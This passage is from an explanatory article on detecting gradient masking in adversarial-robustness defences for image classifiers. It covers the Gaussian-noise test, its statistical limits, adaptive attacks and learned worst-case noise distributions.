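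They credit Athalye and colleagues with breaking all six defences, but the paper by Athalye and colleagues covers only four. Athalye and Carlini broke the other two, pixel deflection and guided denoising, in a separate paper the same year.

The reasoning behind the test goes like this:

1. If a defence moves the nearest errors farther from the pictures, the network makes fewer errors in noise.
2. The defended network makes as many errors in noise as the undefended one.
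3. The defence has therefore not moved the errors, and the attacks on it failed for some other reason.

For a linear classifier and ℓ2 distances, the first premise follows from the half-space formula, and the effect is large enough to measure easily. Suppose the undefended classifier misclassifies 30% of the noisy copies of a picture. A defence that doubles the distance to the nearest error would reduce this to about 15%, and one that triples the distance, to about 6%.

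The premise can fail for ℓ∞ distances, even with a linear classifier. Two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures can have the same error rate in noise while one is 55 times as robust as the other in ℓ∞. A defence that turned the less robust classifier into the more robust one would therefore fail the test. The premise can also fail when the decision boundary is curved, since the errors can move farther from the clean picture and still fill just as much of the shell where the noise lands.

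The test correctly flagged all six defences, which supports the second premise for them but is little evidence about the test in general. All six alter the picture before classification, three of them appeared in the same paper, and Ford and colleagues knew beforehand that all six had failed. The test's false alarm rate can only be measured on defences that work. Ford and colleagues did this with two of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, and the CIFAR-10 network passed but the MNIST network failed.

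### A robust network that fails

The MNIST network got only 78.2% of digits right in noise at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, because it compares each pixel with a threshold. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5. If a digit is purely black and white, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 can't change any rounded pixel. But Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 flips about 5% of them, or around 37 of the 784. An ordinary network adds up many small changes that mostly cancel, so the noise affects it less.

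The result also depends on the kind of noise. When Ford and colleagues shifted pixels at random instead of changing their values, the robust network was more accurate than the ordinary one (93.2% against 89.5%). When they restricted Gaussian noise to the 100 directions in which digits vary most, the robust network was again less accurate (47.1% against 63.3%).

A robust photograph classifier can also fail the test if the noise is too weak. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PGD training lowered accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set from about 93% to 84% in the weakest noise, but raised it by 35 percentage points in the strongest.

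A failed test therefore justifies looking for masking but does not prove it. If a defence's inventors claim only ℓ∞ robustness, they may be able to explain the failure, as one can with thresholding.

### Fragile networks that pass

Training on noise is the easiest way to pass the test without becoming robust. In the same benchmark, a noise-trained network had 99.1% accuracy in noise but no robust accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore warn researchers not to train directly on the noise they use for testing.

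Defences that remove noise raise a similar problem. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise, so a defence that uses one to clean pictures should do well in the test whether or not attacks can fool it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked one such defence on a small sample of photographs, and its accuracy fell to around 20% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

### What does a run without errors prove?

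Suppose a network classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and gets them all right. Its true error rate could still be 0.3%, since a network with that error rate would make no errors on 1,000 copies about 5% of the time. For a linear classifier, an error rate below 0.3% means only that the nearest error is more than 2.75σ away. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples, with 95% confidence.

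| Noisy copies, all classified correctly | Error rate could still be | Distance guaranteed if linear | At σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.75σ | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4.01σ | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 4.53σ | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion | 5.82σ | 0.58 | 2.33 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. At σ = 0.1, even a billion correct answers guarantee only about a third of that distance. Stronger noise extends the guarantee much more than a larger sample does, but networks rarely classify images with strong noise without errors. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, and it classified only 62.2% of test images correctly at the same noise level.

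When a network's boundary is curved, the table gives no guarantee about the clean picture. Randomised smoothing turns such counts into a guarantee, but only for the network's vote over many noisy copies of the picture.

The test works better for comparing two networks at noise levels where both make many errors. One noisy copy of each of 10,000 test pictures is then enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison shows whether a defence has made a network more robust on typical pictures, but it can easily miss rare errors very close to the pictures.

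### Running the test properly

The failures above suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose several noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough that the undefended network gets most pictures wrong.
2. Test the same network with and without the defence. Add a network trained on noise, as Ford and colleagues did, to show how much improvement is possible.
3. Report clean accuracy as well. Give accuracy in noise both for all test pictures and for those that the network gets right without noise, because a defence can look worse in noise simply by making more mistakes on clean pictures.
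4. Add the noise in memory and pass the result straight to the defence, without saving it as a JPEG file first.
5. If the defence is random, repeat the test. Ford and colleagues ran ten trials.
6. If the defence trained on noise or contains a denoiser, use other corruptions too, and give little weight to a good score in Gaussian noise.

The fourth step matters because saving the images can change the result more than the defence does. For example, storing images as JPEGs cut the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network from 57% to 10%.

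Storing the test images as files can reverse a comparison between two networks. At the mildest contrast setting, the noise-trained network was 1.7 points worse than the ordinary one on images kept in memory, but 1.4 points better on the stored files. The CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark doesn't have this problem, because its files store the exact pixel values.

### Why attacks are still necessary

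A successful attack proves that a defence isn't robust, because it produces an actual error within the limit, whereas poor accuracy in noise is only indirect evidence. But testing in noise needs no gradients and only one pass through the network per noisy picture, so it can still work where a full attack would take too much computation or memory. In *DRIFT*, for instance, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) didn't have enough memory to compute full gradients through a diffusion-based defence. Unfortunately, diffusion-based defences are also the most likely to pass a noise test without being robust.

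In their evaluation guidelines, Carlini and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues and recommend testing with Gaussian noise, rotations and common corruptions when a defence claims to improve robustness in general. To detect masking, they instead recommend attacks that don't use gradients, attacks built on a similar network, and a random search within the attack limit.

That random search uses far weaker noise than Ford and colleagues' test, though the two are easy to confuse. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, uniform noise that fills the allowed range acts much like Gaussian noise at σ = 0.018. If the boundary is flat and 0.2 away, the chance that a random sample crosses it is about 10⁻²⁸, so the search will usually find no errors even in an undefended network. But if it finds errors that PGD missed, something is wrong with the PGD attack.

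Another sign of a faulty attack is that it does worse with full access to the network than without it, or succeeds less often when larger changes to the picture are allowed. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that kept 80% accuracy when its inventors attacked it directly but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different network. A better attack reduced its accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the defence.

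Carlini and colleagues consider the most important part of an evaluation to be adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to build them, starting with a search of each defence's paper for possible weaknesses. AutoAttack doesn't replace this work, although one of its four attacks uses no gradients. In Guesmi and Shafique's experiments, a vision transformer with JPEG compression kept 38.1% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the network without the compression. Its accuracy was zero when the attack accounted for the compression.

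Researchers can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in a defence and checking whether the attack finds them. This test would have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. It is more direct than the noise test, because an attack that misses errors known to exist can't show that a defence is free of them.

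### What do papers from 2025 and 2026 use?

Recent papers still measure accuracy in noise, but the defence papers below use other tests for masking. Three papers are too few to show how common the noise test is, though they give examples of what researchers use instead.

Räber and colleagues tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, kept 78.7% accuracy at 8/255 when PGD used Hyperprior's own gradients. When the attacker took the gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%. In another test, PGD worked about as well with random numbers in place of Hyperprior's gradient, so the real gradient had been useless to the attack.

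They conclude that compressors which produce realistic pictures are harder to attack for reasons other than masking. But the attack on the compressor they studied most closely may not have converged. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 24.4% after 10 steps of PGD to 7.5% after 200 and 6.5% after 400. Measuring accuracy in noise as well would have been useful, because it doesn't depend on how long an attack runs.

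Guesmi and Shafique put small filters in front of a network and train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. Averaging the gradients then gives an attacker little useful information. To rule out gradient masking, they checked that the gradients had a normal size and matched the measured change in the loss when they changed the image slightly. They also plotted the loss around an image and ran adaptive attacks. The lowest accuracy they report for one ImageNet network under adaptive AutoAttack is 50.1%.

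Those gradient checks show that the gradient is correct close to the picture, but not that the errors have moved. Filters with conflicting gradients could make the errors harder to find without moving them. Comparing accuracy in noise with and without the filters would help to tell whether the errors moved or just became harder to find, but the main text doesn't report this comparison.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) evaluates defences by the attacker's success rate, the number of queries an attack needs, and the loss of clean accuracy. The noise test matters less here because the defence is designed to mislead attackers who see only the network's output scores, which it can do without changing which inputs the network misclassifies.

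In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use Gaussian noise as a measure of robustness in its own right. They raise the noise level in 100 small steps and plot how the network's prediction error grows. They don't use these curves to detect masking, but such curves would suit the noise test well, since a defence can look good at one noise level and bad at another.

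### Learning the most damaging noise

Gaussian and uniform noise are convenient choices, and a real camera may produce something worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore look for the noise distribution that does the most damage within a size limit. They first proposed the method in 2025. It works like this:

1. A small network sets the parameters of a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. In some versions these depend on the picture, its true label or both.
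2. The program draws a small pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and keeps it within the limit.
3. Training adjusts the mixture so that the patterns lower the classifier's score for the right label relative to the best wrong one.
4. The trained mixture then supplies random noise for the test pictures, and the noise accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right.

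The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network classifies correctly without noise.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 0.00 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 81.3 | 0.01 |

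Learned noise lowers accuracy more than the standard kinds do, probably because the enlarged patterns move neighbouring pixels together, so their effects don't cancel as they do in independent noise. It is still far weaker than an attack. Every network kept at least 74% accuracy in learned noise and almost none under AutoAttack.

In theory, the worst unrestricted distribution would put all its probability on a single adversarial example, so noise accuracy would equal robust accuracy. The measured figures therefore depend on how flexible the mixture is and how well it is trained. A mixture that depends on both the picture and its label should reduce accuracy at least as much as one that depends on the label alone. For ResNet-18 it reduced accuracy less, to 76.3% compared with 64.9%, so the training had not found the worst distribution.

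Learned noise is a harder test for a defence to pass than Gaussian noise, but it loses the simpler test's main advantage of not needing gradients. The training in step 3 uses the classifier's gradients, so a defence that masks them could make the test unreliable, just as it can with PGD.
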